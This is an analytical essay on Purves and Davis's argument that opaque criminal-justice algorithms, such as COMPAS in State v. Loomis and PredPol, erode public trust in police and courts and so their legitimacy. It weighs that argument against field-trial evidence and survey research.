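# Duncan Purves and Jeremy Davis on algorithms, public trust and the legitimacy of criminal justice

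## The 2022 paper, the Loomis case and four kinds of opacity

Courts and police departments in the United States use computer programs to estimate who will commit another crime and where crimes will happen. The people affected, and often the officials too, cannot easily find out how a program reached its result. In *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2022), the philosophers Duncan Purves and Jeremy Davis argue that this opacity makes police and courts less trustworthy, and that this loss weakens their legitimacy, roughly their right to command and coerce. They open with *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a sentencing appeal before the Wisconsin Supreme Court.

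### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him on five counts. Loomis denied any role in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three charges under an arrangement that still let the judge consider them at sentencing. The two admitted offences carried a maximum of seventeen and a half years.

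The judge also had a presentence report with a COMPAS score attached. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a risk assessment tool that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. Northpointe, a private company, designed it to help corrections departments place and supervise offenders. It uses information from the criminal file and an interview to compare the person with similar people in its data, then gives scores from one to ten for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor still cited them as sentencing factors. The judge then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, including his history on supervision,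 and the risk assessment. Loomis was sentenced to six years of confinement and five of extended supervision.

On appeal, Loomis argued, among other things, that he could not check whether the score was accurate. Northpointe treated COMPAS as a trade secret and did not disclose how it calculated the scores or weighed the factors. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument because Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, could correct the 21 listed questions and answers about his record (twelve previous arrests, for instance), and could use other evidence to argue that the score was wrong.

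That reply is incomplete, because a defendant who can correct the inputs still cannot tell which of them mattered. The dispute over gender in the same case shows the difficulty. Loomis contended that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state contended that it only compared men with other men. Neither side could prove its point because the method was secret. The court held that the use of gender promoted accuracy, but it did not determine which side had described that use correctly.

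The court did restrict what judges may do with the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and a score may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. A judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score now had to carry a written warning on these limits and on five further points:

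- Northpointe has kept the weighting of factors and the scoring method secret.
- The scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
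- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack, concurring, wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, also concurring, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of the tool had been "a significant problem". At oral argument the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers. The court had also turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief on the subject.

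The Loomis case is weaker than it looks as an example of a secret formula sending a man to prison. The trial judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that the score had carried little or no weight. But at the sentencing hearing, the same judge had told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community. So even with a full transcript, it is hard to say how much the score counted, which is one of the things Purves and Davis mean by opacity.

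### The tools and their present use

Risk assessment tools began in probation and parole departments and spread to sentencing and bail. By 2016 some states, including Kentucky, required sentencing judges to consider the results. Courts still use the scores. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, found that judges in pretrial hearings invoked the scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions they were making under pressure from caseloads, the law and public scrutiny. In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) say that algorithms have a growing influence on criminal justice decisions.

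Predictive policing is the use of data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. The best-known system for forecasting where is PredPol, which the Los Angeles Police Department began trying out in 2011. Davis, Purves and colleagues (2022) explain in *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* that its designers started from the finding that one crime tends to bring a spike of similar crimes nearby. They trained the program on the type, place and time of past crimes. Officers then saw a map with boxes, 500 feet on a side, marking where car theft or theft from cars was most likely during their shift. Other systems score people. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, gave residents points for arrests and for being suspected of certain offences, and added more for anyone who appeared in five or more crime reports, including as a victim or witness.

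Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and was due to close at the end of 2023. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that a larger firm, SoundThinking, hired its engineers and moved its customers to a patrol platform called Resource Router, though SoundThinking said it had not bought any crime-prediction code. The Markup also checked 23,631 of the program's 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type during the relevant shift. Plainfield is one small city, and many crimes go unreported, but with so few matches, neither fact is enough to defend the program.

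Predictive systems running in 2026 are hard to list in full because departments publicise them unevenly. Davis, Purves and colleagues had already found it impossible to determine the number of users when Santa Cruz and Oakland were banning the technology and other cities were expanding it. Police and judges have also used language models. Since 2024 the body-camera maker Axon has sold Draft One, which drafts police reports from recorded audio, and in the same year a federal appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, described consulting ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of a word in an insurance policy. The 2022 argument about trust concerns systems that score people, which neither of these uses does.

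### The authors' related papers

The trust paper belongs to a small group of works that includes *Five Ethical Challenges*, a survey Davis and Purves wrote with Juan Gilbert and Schuyler Sturm. The survey covers racial bias and civil liberties, the choice of data and purposes, the standard a system has to meet, transparency, and accountability to the community. Its discussion of standards is more favorable to algorithms than the trust paper is, because the four writers point out that human judgment is a black box too.

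In *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* (2022), which he wrote alone, Purves grants for the sake of argument that a forecasting system might be effective and free of racial bias. He argues that it could still be unfair, because it may place the burdens of police attention on innocent members of some racial groups who have not consented to it. The trust argument also concerns a wrong that would remain after engineers had fixed the bias.

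In *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, Purves and Davis (2023) return to COMPAS. They start from the news organisation ProPublica's finding that the program wrongly rated Black defendants as medium or high risk about twice as often as white defendants, and they compare two ways to fix this. One uses different predictive factors, or different weights, for each racial group. The other keeps a single scoring system but sets a higher bar for calling a Black defendant high risk. They think the first could in principle benefit every group, while the second disadvantages all white defendants in advance. They leave open whether that difference makes the second impermissible. When they wrote about this question for the *Mississippi Free Press*, Purves was an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Florida and Davis was a postdoctoral associate there. The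 university's *Duncan Purves* page lists a 2025 paper he co-authored on a technique for debiasing patrol software.

### What makes an algorithm opaque

Scholars have no agreed definition of algorithmic opacity. Purves and Davis count an algorithm as opaque, to some degree, if either of these conditions holds:

(a) the decision-maker or the people affected cannot easily find out what any single feature of the world contributed to the algorithm's result; or

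(b) people cannot easily understand how the result figures in the decision.

Loomis's case meets both conditions. Nobody in the courtroom could say how his gender had affected his score (condition a), and it is unclear from the record how the score affected his sentence (condition b). Because either condition is enough for opacity, even a ten-line checklist with published point values would be opaque if a judge used it without saying how.

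The authors chose a broad definition on purpose, so that it would take in several sources of opacity. They distinguish four.

| Source | What stands in the way | Example | Could disclosure alone cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | The vendor protects its code as intellectual property | A New York prisoner lost a parole decision after an error in his input data, and could not get at the algorithm to prove that the error had mattered | Yes. Regulators could make vendors waive their rights, at least for the accused and for oversight groups |
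| Technical | Reading the code takes training that most people lack | A Los Angeles police captain said PredPol involved "a mathematical equation I know nothing about" | No. Most people could not follow the code, even with an expert explaining it |
| Fundamental | Machine learning produces decision rules too complex for anyone to interpret | A system that goes on learning from new data until even its builders cannot follow it | No. There is nothing intelligible to disclose |
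| Implementation | Agencies keep quiet about how they use the system | Los Angeles officers refused to tell the sociologist Sarah Brayne how a system worked; many defendants are surprised to learn that an algorithm will influence their sentence | Yes. The agency could make its use public |

Removing one of these obstacles can leave another in place. If Northpointe had published its formula, an expert witness could have examined it, but Loomis himself would probably have understood little more than before. Disclosure would still have helped him considerably, since defendants normally rely on experts for technical evidence. A critic could add that technical opacity is common, since few patients understand an MRI scanner and nobody thinks this makes hospitals illegitimate. Purves and Davis accept the comparison but answer that criminal justice is special because fair treatment is part of its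 purpose and defendants have a right to due process.

Fundamental opacity is the least well supported of the four. Purves and Davis describe it for machine learning in general and name no police or court system that suffers from it. Their claim that such systems grow more opaque as they learn applies only to models that someone keeps retraining. The complexity may also do little to improve performance. Abrahamson's opinion in *Loomis* cites a 2014 study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests performed as well as COMPAS. Anyone could understand a model like that. If simple models work as well as complex ones, much of the opacity in courtrooms comes from commercial and administrative choices, which courts and legislatures can reverse.

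### The argument in outline

Two complaints about opacity were familiar before 2022. One is that it can hide unfair treatment, because a defendant who cannot learn how a program produced a score cannot know whether the process was fair. The other is that it makes it hard to hold a program or its designers accountable for a result that nobody can explain. Purves and Davis accept both complaints and add a third.

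1. Citizens have no feasible choice but to count on police and courts for peace, security and justice. To be fully trustworthy, these institutions must be competent, must respond by design to the fact that people depend on them, and must give people adequate reason to believe both things.
2. Opaque algorithms undermine this. They make it hard for an institution to show that no bias hides behind a neutral-looking procedure, and they can erode its competence as well.
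3. An institution that becomes less trustworthy becomes less legitimate, both in the eyes of the public and in its actual moral claim to authority.
4. Opaque algorithms therefore threaten the legitimacy of police and courts.

Purves and Davis say the problem can persist even when an algorithm meets reasonable standards of fairness and is more accurate than the humans it assists. This makes their complaint new. Someone worried only about hidden unfairness should relax on learning that a secret tool is fair, but Purves and Davis think the public is owed good reason to believe the tool is fair and still lacks it.

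Purves and Davis also assume that the police exist to promote peace, security and justice. Some critics hold that American policing really functions to surveil and oppress poor people of color. Purves and Davis set that view aside, saying that if it is right, their account implies that the police are untrustworthy with or without algorithms.

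## Whether opacity makes police and courts less trustworthy

### Trustworthy people and trustworthy institutions

Purves and Davis build their account of institutions out of philosophical work on trust between individuals. They begin with Annette Baier, who in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986) described trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". That describes the attitude but leaves open when the attitude is fitting. For this they turn to Karen Jones's "Trustworthiness" (2012). On Jones's account, a person B is trustworthy toward A in some area of life if two things hold:

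- B is competent in that area.
- If A were counting on B there, B would treat that fact as a compelling reason to do what A is counting on.

A teacher who knows the subject but grades fairly only for fear of getting caught meets the first condition and fails the second.

Much of this easily applies to police and courts. The state has a monopoly on force, so citizens count on these institutions for security whether they trust them or not. Institutions can also be more or less competent, and Purves and Davis insist that an institution's competence is more than the competence of the people in it. Their example is the Rampart scandal in the Los Angeles Police Department, which implicated as many as 70 officers in crimes that included stealing cocaine from evidence lockers and selling it. The department's own inquiry found that supervision was too weak to make officers follow policy. Purves and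 Davis think this weakness would have made the department less competent even if no officer had ever exploited it.

Motive is harder to apply to institutions, because it is unclear whether an institution can treat anything as a reason. Karen Cook, Russell Hardin and Margaret Levi concluded in *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005) that citizens cannot reasonably trust institutions, because institutions have no motives and citizens don't know the officials well enough to judge theirs. They wrote that people instead need "devices that are de facto alternatives to trustworthiness". Purves and Davis answer by replacing motive with design. An institution is responsive to people's dependence if its mechanisms, operations and incentives are meant to make its representatives act as people count on them to act, and succeed in doing so. A strong internal affairs division helps, and one outside the police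 department helps more, without changing any officer's motives.

This departs from Jones more than it seems to. Internal affairs works largely by making officers afraid of getting caught, the same motive that disqualified the teacher. The result is close to the "devices" of Cook, Hardin and Levi, and the disagreement is partly about whether to call it trustworthiness. Purves and Davis more or less accept this, since they invite anyone who objects to call the property "quasi-trustworthiness". The concession barely weakens their argument, which requires only a property that opacity damages and that matters for legitimacy, whatever it is called.

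They then add a condition about evidence. Baier had pointed out that nobody can start trusting on command, without cause. Jones therefore calls a person "richly" trustworthy only if that person is also willing and able to signal where others can count on them. A teacher does this by giving proper feedback, which shows students that their grades did not depend on the teacher's mood. In the institutional version, a police department or court is richly trustworthy toward a person if it is competent, is responsive by design to that person's dependence on it, and gives that person adequate reason to believe both.

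The argument that follows depends mostly on the evidence condition. A court can use a secret tool that is fair and accurate without becoming less competent or less responsive, so the claim that opacity still does damage in such cases is mainly about rich trustworthiness.

### Discrimination masking

Few of the algorithms that police and courts use take race as an input, so their results look neutral. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst warned in "Big Data's Disparate Impact" (2016) that this appearance can be misleading. An agency could train a program on records that reflect past prejudice, such as skewed arrest data, and then defend the results by saying that the program didn't use race. This is called discrimination masking. An agency can also reproduce the old bias without knowing it.

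A watchdog group would need the training data, the rules for labelling it, and advanced statistical skills to find out whether a department is doing this, and each source of opacity makes the check harder. Purves and Davis conclude that the mere prospect of masking does damage, because even a department that treats everyone equally cannot show that it does. They expect the damage to be worst for Black Americans, who already have reasons to suspect police discrimination.

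The mere prospect of hidden bias can't be quite enough to make a police department untrustworthy. Almost any procedure that involves discretion gives officials some room to hide bias, so by that test no department would ever have been trustworthy. Purves and Davis need a possibility of bias that people have specific grounds to take seriously and no practical way to rule out. They also say that opacity suggests an unwillingness to signal. That holds for a department that chose secrecy or signed a contract requiring it, but it is less convincing for one whose officers simply can't follow the mathematics.

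The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used the race-blindness defence for its "prolific offender" program, under which it scored residents and sent deputies to visit those it listed. *Five Ethical Challenges* recounts that after the *Tampa Bay Times* exposed the program in 2020, the office replied that its system was "blind to anything but the criminal history of an individual". Davis, Purves and their co-authors answer that arrests and suspicion depend on officers' choices, so a score that uses them can be racially biased even if it doesn't include race. The office's description was also wrong, because the score counted being a suspect, witness or victim, which is not criminal history.

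In 2021 the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, sued on behalf of four residents. One was on the list and three were parents of listed children, according to the Institute for Justice (2025). The sheriff's office settled on the eve of trial in December 2024. Wilson (2024), in *Case Closed*, an account from the same firm, lists three constitutional admissions:

- Deputies had gone beyond the ordinary visitor's licence to knock on a door, in breach of the Fourth Amendment. Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024) also reports this one.
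- The visits had interfered with family relationships, which the First Amendment protects.
- They had interfered with the plaintiffs' liberty without due process, contrary to the Fourteenth Amendment.

The office promised never to restart the program, and the federal court kept the power to enforce that promise. The R Street Institute, a think tank, puts the payment at $105,000.

None of the admissions concerns race, so the litigation never settled whether the scoring was racially biased. It did establish how deputies used the list. They cited families for long grass and missing house numbers, and one deputy wrote in an email that the goal was to "get them to move away or go to prison". The scoring was simple, and a lawyer on the case called it "a glorified Excel spreadsheet". Pasco is therefore poor evidence about algorithms too complex to understand, but much better evidence about secrecy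 over how police use them. The office publicly defended how the score worked, while the purpose of the list came out through former deputies and the lawsuit.

### Whether checking the results is enough

Purves and Davis argue that learning whether a secret tool discriminates can require looking inside the program. Comparing its results across racial groups is enough when the question is purely statistical, but they hold that discrimination also depends on how a decision came about. They draw on the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's 2020 account of "compounding injustice". Suppose that leaving school early predicts reoffending, and that Black defendants more often left early because their schools were worse. A tool that counts schooling then uses one injustice as a reason for further harsh treatment. Two tools could give everyone the same scores while only one of them did this, so comparing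 scores would not reveal the difference.

Results are also hard to interpret without a fair baseline. Jeffrey Brantingham and Matthew Valasik compared arrests on days when PredPol directed patrols with arrests on days when human analysts did, and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of those arrested. *Five Ethical Challenges* argues that this is reassuring only if arrests under the analysts were fair.

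Hellman's point supports a more limited kind of disclosure than the broad definition of opacity might suggest. To spot compounding injustice, an outsider needs to know which factors a tool uses and roughly how much each one matters, but often doesn't need the source code. For example, Purves notes in *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* that PredPol used reported crimes and left out arrests. Someone who reports a stolen car usually doesn't know the thief's race, so prejudice against suspects is unlikely to influence the report. Knowing that the program leaves out arrests therefore removes much of the original suspicion, although other distortions remain possible. Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely than white Americans to say they would definitely report a violent crime, so such a program might send too few police to their neighborhoods.

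### Competence and the field trials

Opacity could also reduce trustworthiness by making officials worse at their jobs. Purves and Davis argue that agencies increasingly expect officers to follow the software over their own judgment, and that officers can't absorb its methods into their own skills. The best evidence on this is mixed. Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, in *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft* (2020), drew on more than 100 ride-alongs with officers in a large city department. Some officers feared that the technology would push their expertise aside, while others said the forecasts had deepened their knowledge of the job.

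Even if individual officers lose some skill, the institution might gain overall. It might also show a higher-order competence by recognising its officers' limits and finding something better. Purves and Davis reply that there was hardly any evidence of such gains, and that agencies had done little to look for any and had no clear procedures for dealing with a program's errors. They see a practical dilemma, since a department that knows its weaknesses has good reason to try plausible but unproven methods. The strength of their reply depends on the field trials.

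Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, reported the results most favorable to software. They adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. For each box on the map, 150 metres on a side, the expected rate of crime at time t is

μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's steady background rate, and the sum runs over past crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. Each past crime temporarily raises the expected rate. It triggers θ follow-on crimes on average, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. The program ranked the boxes and picked the top 20 for each shift. Human analysts picked 20 boxes of their own.

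The researchers measured accuracy using boxes that officers had not received, so that patrols would not affect the result. They later compared the analysts with a simple method that ranks boxes by the number of crimes in the previous seven days.

| Share of crimes falling inside the chosen boxes | Software | Analyst | Seven-day count | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
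| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Southwest Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The software forecast better in all three places, but it is much less clear whether it also reduced crime. In three Los Angeles divisions, over a total of 510 days, a random draw decided each day whether officers got the software's map or the analyst's, and the officers did not know which. The headline result, a 7.4 percent drop in crime with the software, comes from a regression of daily crime on the minutes officers spent in the boxes. It compares average patrol levels with no such patrols, not software days with analyst days. Officers visited the boxes in their spare time, and they have more of it on quiet days, so the relationship may partly reflect low crime leading to more patrolling.

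In a direct comparison, crime counts were nearly the same with the software as with the analysts. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 crimes on 62 software days and 347 on 62 analyst days. In North Hollywood, the averages were 8.7 and 8.9 a day. The regression estimates favor the software, with about 0.98 fewer crimes per 1,000 minutes of patrol, compared with 0.47 fewer for the analysts. But the gap of 0.51 has a standard error of roughly 0.67, so it could easily be due to chance. The research team was also not independent. Of its seven authors, two had co-founded PredPol, three sat on its advisory board, and two worked for the police forces in the trial.

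The research institute RAND had no such stake when it evaluated a 2012 experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana. The city's police department built its own model to estimate the chance of a property crime in each block over the next month. Three districts used the forecasts, while three control districts sent extra patrols to places where crimes had recently clustered. RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more with the forecasts, but the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect, and the police carried it out unevenly. They never held the monthly planning meetings, and the hours they spent on the program fell by more than 60 percent. In two districts under one command, property crime dropped 35 percent relative to the control districts during the first four months, when effort was high, but the improvement did not last. RAND could not tell whether the command's tactics had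 caused the drop.

In the larger Philadelphia trial, described in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups. One group told officers at roll call where the software predicted crime. Another also assigned a marked car to those places, a third assigned an unmarked car, and the fourth worked as usual without the software. The experiment ran for three months on property crime and three on violent crime. The marked cars were associated with a 31 percent drop in property crime in and around the forecast areas. According to Ratcliffe's project page, *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, the drop amounted to about three crimes per district over three months and was not statistically significant. The other approaches brought no benefit. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*,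 a US Justice Department rating, lists a significant increase in violent crime in the roll-call districts and concludes that the experiment did not have its intended effects overall.

The Philadelphia trial is also limited as evidence of competence because the control districts had neither the forecasts nor a dedicated car. If the marked cars did prevent crime, the trial can't show whether they would have prevented just as much in places an experienced sergeant had picked. Better trials are hard to design because so few crimes happen in such small areas. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, considered four alternative designs and found that only one, with larger areas, would have had adequate statistical power.

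Later reviews still find little rigorous evidence. The R Street Institute cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based forecasting and found only six that met the strictest standard of evidence. A participant in the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) was still recommending randomized trials to validate the models. Meijer and Wessels's *Predictive Policing* (2019) found little support for the claimed benefits and no empirical evidence for the drawbacks critics claim.

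Purves and Davis are therefore right that nobody has shown a clear gain in crime prevention. Their complaint that agencies did not look for evidence fits Los Angeles better than Shreveport and Philadelphia, whose police departments both took part in federally funded experiments with outside researchers. *Five Ethical Challenges* reports that Los Angeles police had used PredPol for almost ten years before an inspector general found that officers were inconsistently recording their time in the areas the program flagged. Without good records, the department could hardly judge whether the program worked.

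### How good is good enough?

*Five Ethical Challenges* asks whether forecasting better than analysts, as a program did in Kent and Los Angeles, is a high enough standard. The paper quotes the law professor Andrew Ferguson, who suspects that the program and the analyst may both be terrible. In Los Angeles, the program was more than twice as accurate as the analyst but still missed over 95 percent of the crimes. Its boxes covered only about 1.3 percent of the division's area, though, so nobody should have expected them to catch most crime. The paper also argues that a department that waits for a near-perfect tool keeps using its inferior methods in the meantime. It does not settle on a standard.

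Purves offers a more useful standard in *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing*, where he counts a policing method as effective if it serves the legitimate aims of policing better than the feasible alternatives do. Human analysts are only one alternative. In Southwest Los Angeles, the seven-day count, which anyone could do by hand, did slightly better than the analyst, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. The aftershock model did better still, and its formula is public. If a department can get the same accuracy from a method it can explain, an opaque product adds no competence to make up for the loss of evidence. The same argument applies to COMPAS and its simple four-factor rival.

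### The double-standard objection

One objection is that people are opaque too. A judge may not know why one defendant seemed more dangerous than another, and the judge's explanation may leave out the real cause. If opacity makes an institution less trustworthy, courts already had this problem before they started using algorithms.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, whom *Five Ethical Challenges* quotes, argue that algorithms are easier to examine than people. Even when nobody can follow a program's reasoning, researchers can study how its makers built it and experiment with its behavior, "two activities that are impossible with humans". They could, for instance, change one fact about a defendant, run the program again and see whether the score moves. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a well-calibrated program can counterbalance an official who intends to discriminate.

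Davis, Purves and their co-authors concede much of this. They write that a program is not obviously harder to inspect for bias than a person, and that software might well meet a standard set by human performance. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing*, Purves adds that software has the advantage of being less prone to biased hunches. These concessions are hard to reconcile with the trust argument, which treats opacity as a special problem for algorithms.

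One reply is that a human analyst can explain and defend a method. The analysts in the 2015 trial did have methods that others could describe and criticise. The analyst in Kent looked mainly at where known offenders lived and worked, while those in Los Angeles put their boxes on small clusters of recent crimes. But such descriptions are incomplete. When Mohler and colleagues checked the analysts' choices, they found that between 7 and 20 percent of the boxes were in places where no crime happened during the experiment. They suggest that picking 20 places every shift may strain a person's working memory, which no analyst would offer as a reason for a choice. The analyst can still give a justification that other people can dispute, and this has some value even if it does not cover everything that caused the decision.

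A stronger reply is that the advantage Kleinberg and colleagues describe depends on access to the program. Researchers can experiment on a program only if someone lets them run it, and Loomis's lawyers could not change an answer and see how his score changed. The argument therefore gives good reason to prefer an algorithm to a human judge only if the algorithm is open. It also assumes that the choice is between a person and a program. In sentencing and on patrol, a person receives the program's output and may follow it, ignore it or cite it selectively. The defendant still faces the judge's opaque reasoning, along with an opaque score.

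## From lost trustworthiness to lost legitimacy

Purves and Davis argue that opaque algorithms threaten legitimacy in two senses. Descriptive legitimacy is the degree to which people believe that an institution's authority is proper, which social scientists can measure with surveys. Normative legitimacy is the actual moral justification of the institution's authority to command and coerce, which surveys cannot establish. A corrupt state that fooled its citizens into trusting it would have descriptive legitimacy without normative legitimacy.

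### Distrust and cooperation

The descriptive argument draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's work. In *Trust in the Law* (2002), Tyler and Yuen Huo found that people who saw legal authorities as legitimate were more likely to report obeying the law in everyday life and going to the authorities for help. Sunshine and Tyler, in *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support*, compared legitimacy with rival explanations of public support for the police, such as the risk of getting caught, how well the police fight crime and how fairly they distribute their services. Research in this tradition has found that perceived legitimacy predicts compliance and cooperation at least as well as fear of punishment.

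Some researchers define legitimacy as the belief that authorities are proper and just. Others count an institution as legitimate to the extent that people trust it. On the second definition, losing trust is losing legitimacy, so researchers can test only whether people then behave differently.

Purves and Davis think public distrust can make the police less trustworthy through a feedback loop. People who distrust the police obey the law less and report fewer crimes. Detectives then solve fewer cases, because they depend on witnesses to describe suspects and on victims of domestic violence to come forward. A department that solves fewer cases is less competent and so less trustworthy, which gives people more reason to distrust it.

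Purves and Davis don't estimate how strong each step is, but that strength determines whether trust levels off or collapses. If each point of lost trust leads, through lower cooperation, to another half point lost in the next round, an initial loss of one point grows to two and levels off (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). Trust collapses only if each lost point leads to at least one more.

The criminologists Nagin and Telep (2020) make the main challenge to the causal claim. Their paper, *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reviews research on procedural justice, which means treating people with respect, deciding neutrally and letting them explain themselves. They accept that people who feel fairly treated tend to see the police as legitimate and to report obeying the law. But they find a lack of evidence that a policy of fairer treatment would raise perceived legitimacy and thereby make people obey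 more. They also argue that people form their views of the police over a lifetime, from family, community, culture and history, so a few encounters may not change much. And they doubt that fairer treatment would do much to reduce theft or violence, because laws against such acts have an enduring legitimacy.

That objection does more damage to the claim that distrust leads to crime than to the other half of the loop, the claim that distrust makes the police less effective. Someone can despise the local police and still think robbery is wrong, so distrust may not produce many robbers. But the same person may well decide not to phone the police after seeing a robbery, and this alone would make detectives less effective. The point about lifetime influences is harder to answer, because if attitudes to the police are that stable, a scoring program is unlikely to shift them much by itself. It might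 have more effect on people whose history with the police already gives them reason to expect bad treatment.

Tyler replied to an earlier version of the critique in 2017. He largely agreed that there had been few experiments in policing, but argued that experiments in other settings gave enough support to go ahead with reforms. *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (2022), by Weisburd, Telep (one of the two critics) and colleagues, has since reported a randomized trial in several cities. Officers who had intensive training in procedural justice treated people at high-crime places more fairly and made fewer arrests. Residents' perceptions of police harassment and violence improved, and crime fell. The trial is good evidence for the training but weaker evidence for the loop, because the officers' conduct also changed, and crime may have fallen for reasons unrelated to how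 legitimate the police seemed.

Experimental evidence also suggests that how the police treat people affects attitudes towards the police. In *‘I can see that it’s bad for them’*, a 2025 experiment with about 300 participants, trust in the police averaged 3.70 among people who saw an example of fair police treatment and 3.01 among those who saw unfair treatment. Perceived legitimacy averaged 3.28 and 2.80 respectively. But these are immediate reactions to a described case, and they don't show whether anyone would later refuse to help the police.

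The research review *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* describes a trial in which police in St. Louis County, Missouri, sent extra patrols to some high-crime residential areas. In the short term, residents there trusted the police less than residents of the control areas did, but in the long term they were more likely to cooperate. Trust may have recovered in between, so the trial does not refute the loop, but it shows that a drop in trust need not start a downward spiral.

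### Whether algorithms lower trust

The argument works only if opaque algorithms lower trust. The polls Purves and Davis cite are now mainly of historical interest. In 2020, 48 percent of Black Americans had very little or no confidence in their local police to treat Black and white people equally, compared with 12 percent of white Americans. In a 2018 Pew survey, 61 percent of Black and 49 percent of white respondents thought that risk scores were unfair to people up for parole. Neither poll isolated the effect of opacity on trust. Someone who calls a parole score unfair may object to racial bias or to any use of statistics.

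Opacity can protect trust for a while, because people can't distrust the police over a program they don't know about. According to the paper, a court that doesn't disclose its tool has already become less trustworthy, but its descriptive legitimacy won't suffer until someone finds out.

Experiments give a better idea of how people react once they do know. In *Artificial fairness?*, Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021) gave 642 people in the UK a short story about a police officer who relied on either experience or an algorithm. The officer had to decide either whether to stop and search someone or whether to send more officers to a crime hotspot, and the decision turned out well or badly. The results below are on the researchers' trust scale, where zero is about average.

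| What guided the officer | Stop and search | Sending officers to a hotspot |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's own knowledge and experience | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| An algorithm | 0.10 | −0.41 |

The algorithm made no difference to trust in the search, but it lowered trust in the hotspot decision by about three quarters of a standard deviation. Hobson and colleagues suggest that the British public may be so aware of human bias in stop and search that a machine seems no worse. Of the two stories, the hotspot one resembles PredPol, so this result supports the worry about predictive policing. The abstract reports that people saw algorithmic decisions as less fair, but the full results show no significant difference overall. Trust also depended more on whether the outcome was good or bad, which made a difference of 0.46, than on whether an officer or an algorithm made the decision, which made a difference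 of 0.31.

In *Big Data, Machine Judges, and the Legitimacy of the Criminal Justice System*, Simmons (2018) found that advice from a computer program had almost no effect on how fair people thought a bail hearing was. About 600 people read about a hearing for a man charged with armed robbery. The judge set bail at $4,000 or $20,000, either alone or on the program's advice. With low bail, 84 percent thought the process fair when the judge decided alone and 80 percent when the program advised. With high bail, the figures were 81 and 83 percent. Of the 286 people in the program groups who explained their answer, only 60 mentioned the computer, and 43 of those thought it made the process fairer. But Simmons had told everyone in these groups that the program was highly accurate, the kind of assurance that defendants like Loomis could not check.

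Both experiments varied whether the official used an algorithm, but not how much people could learn about it. A 2018 survey by A. J. Wang of Yale Law School comes closer to testing that. As Simmons recounts, Wang asked 3,369 people to judge the fairness of different aids to a judge's decision. Without information about accuracy, they rated algorithms as less fair than sentencing guidelines or a psychologist's advice, and they also assumed that algorithms were less accurate. When Wang told them that the algorithm was more accurate, about two-thirds preferred it. *Machine learning in bail decisions and judges' trustworthiness* (Morin-Martel, 2023) reports that Wang also made people choose between a transparent algorithm and a more accurate but opaque one, and 63.4 percent chose the opaque one.

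Most people, then, would give up some transparency for accuracy. But more than a third did not pick the more accurate tool, which suggests that at least some of them cared about opacity. Wang's question also told people which tool was better, whereas Purves and Davis are worried about a public that has no good way of knowing this.

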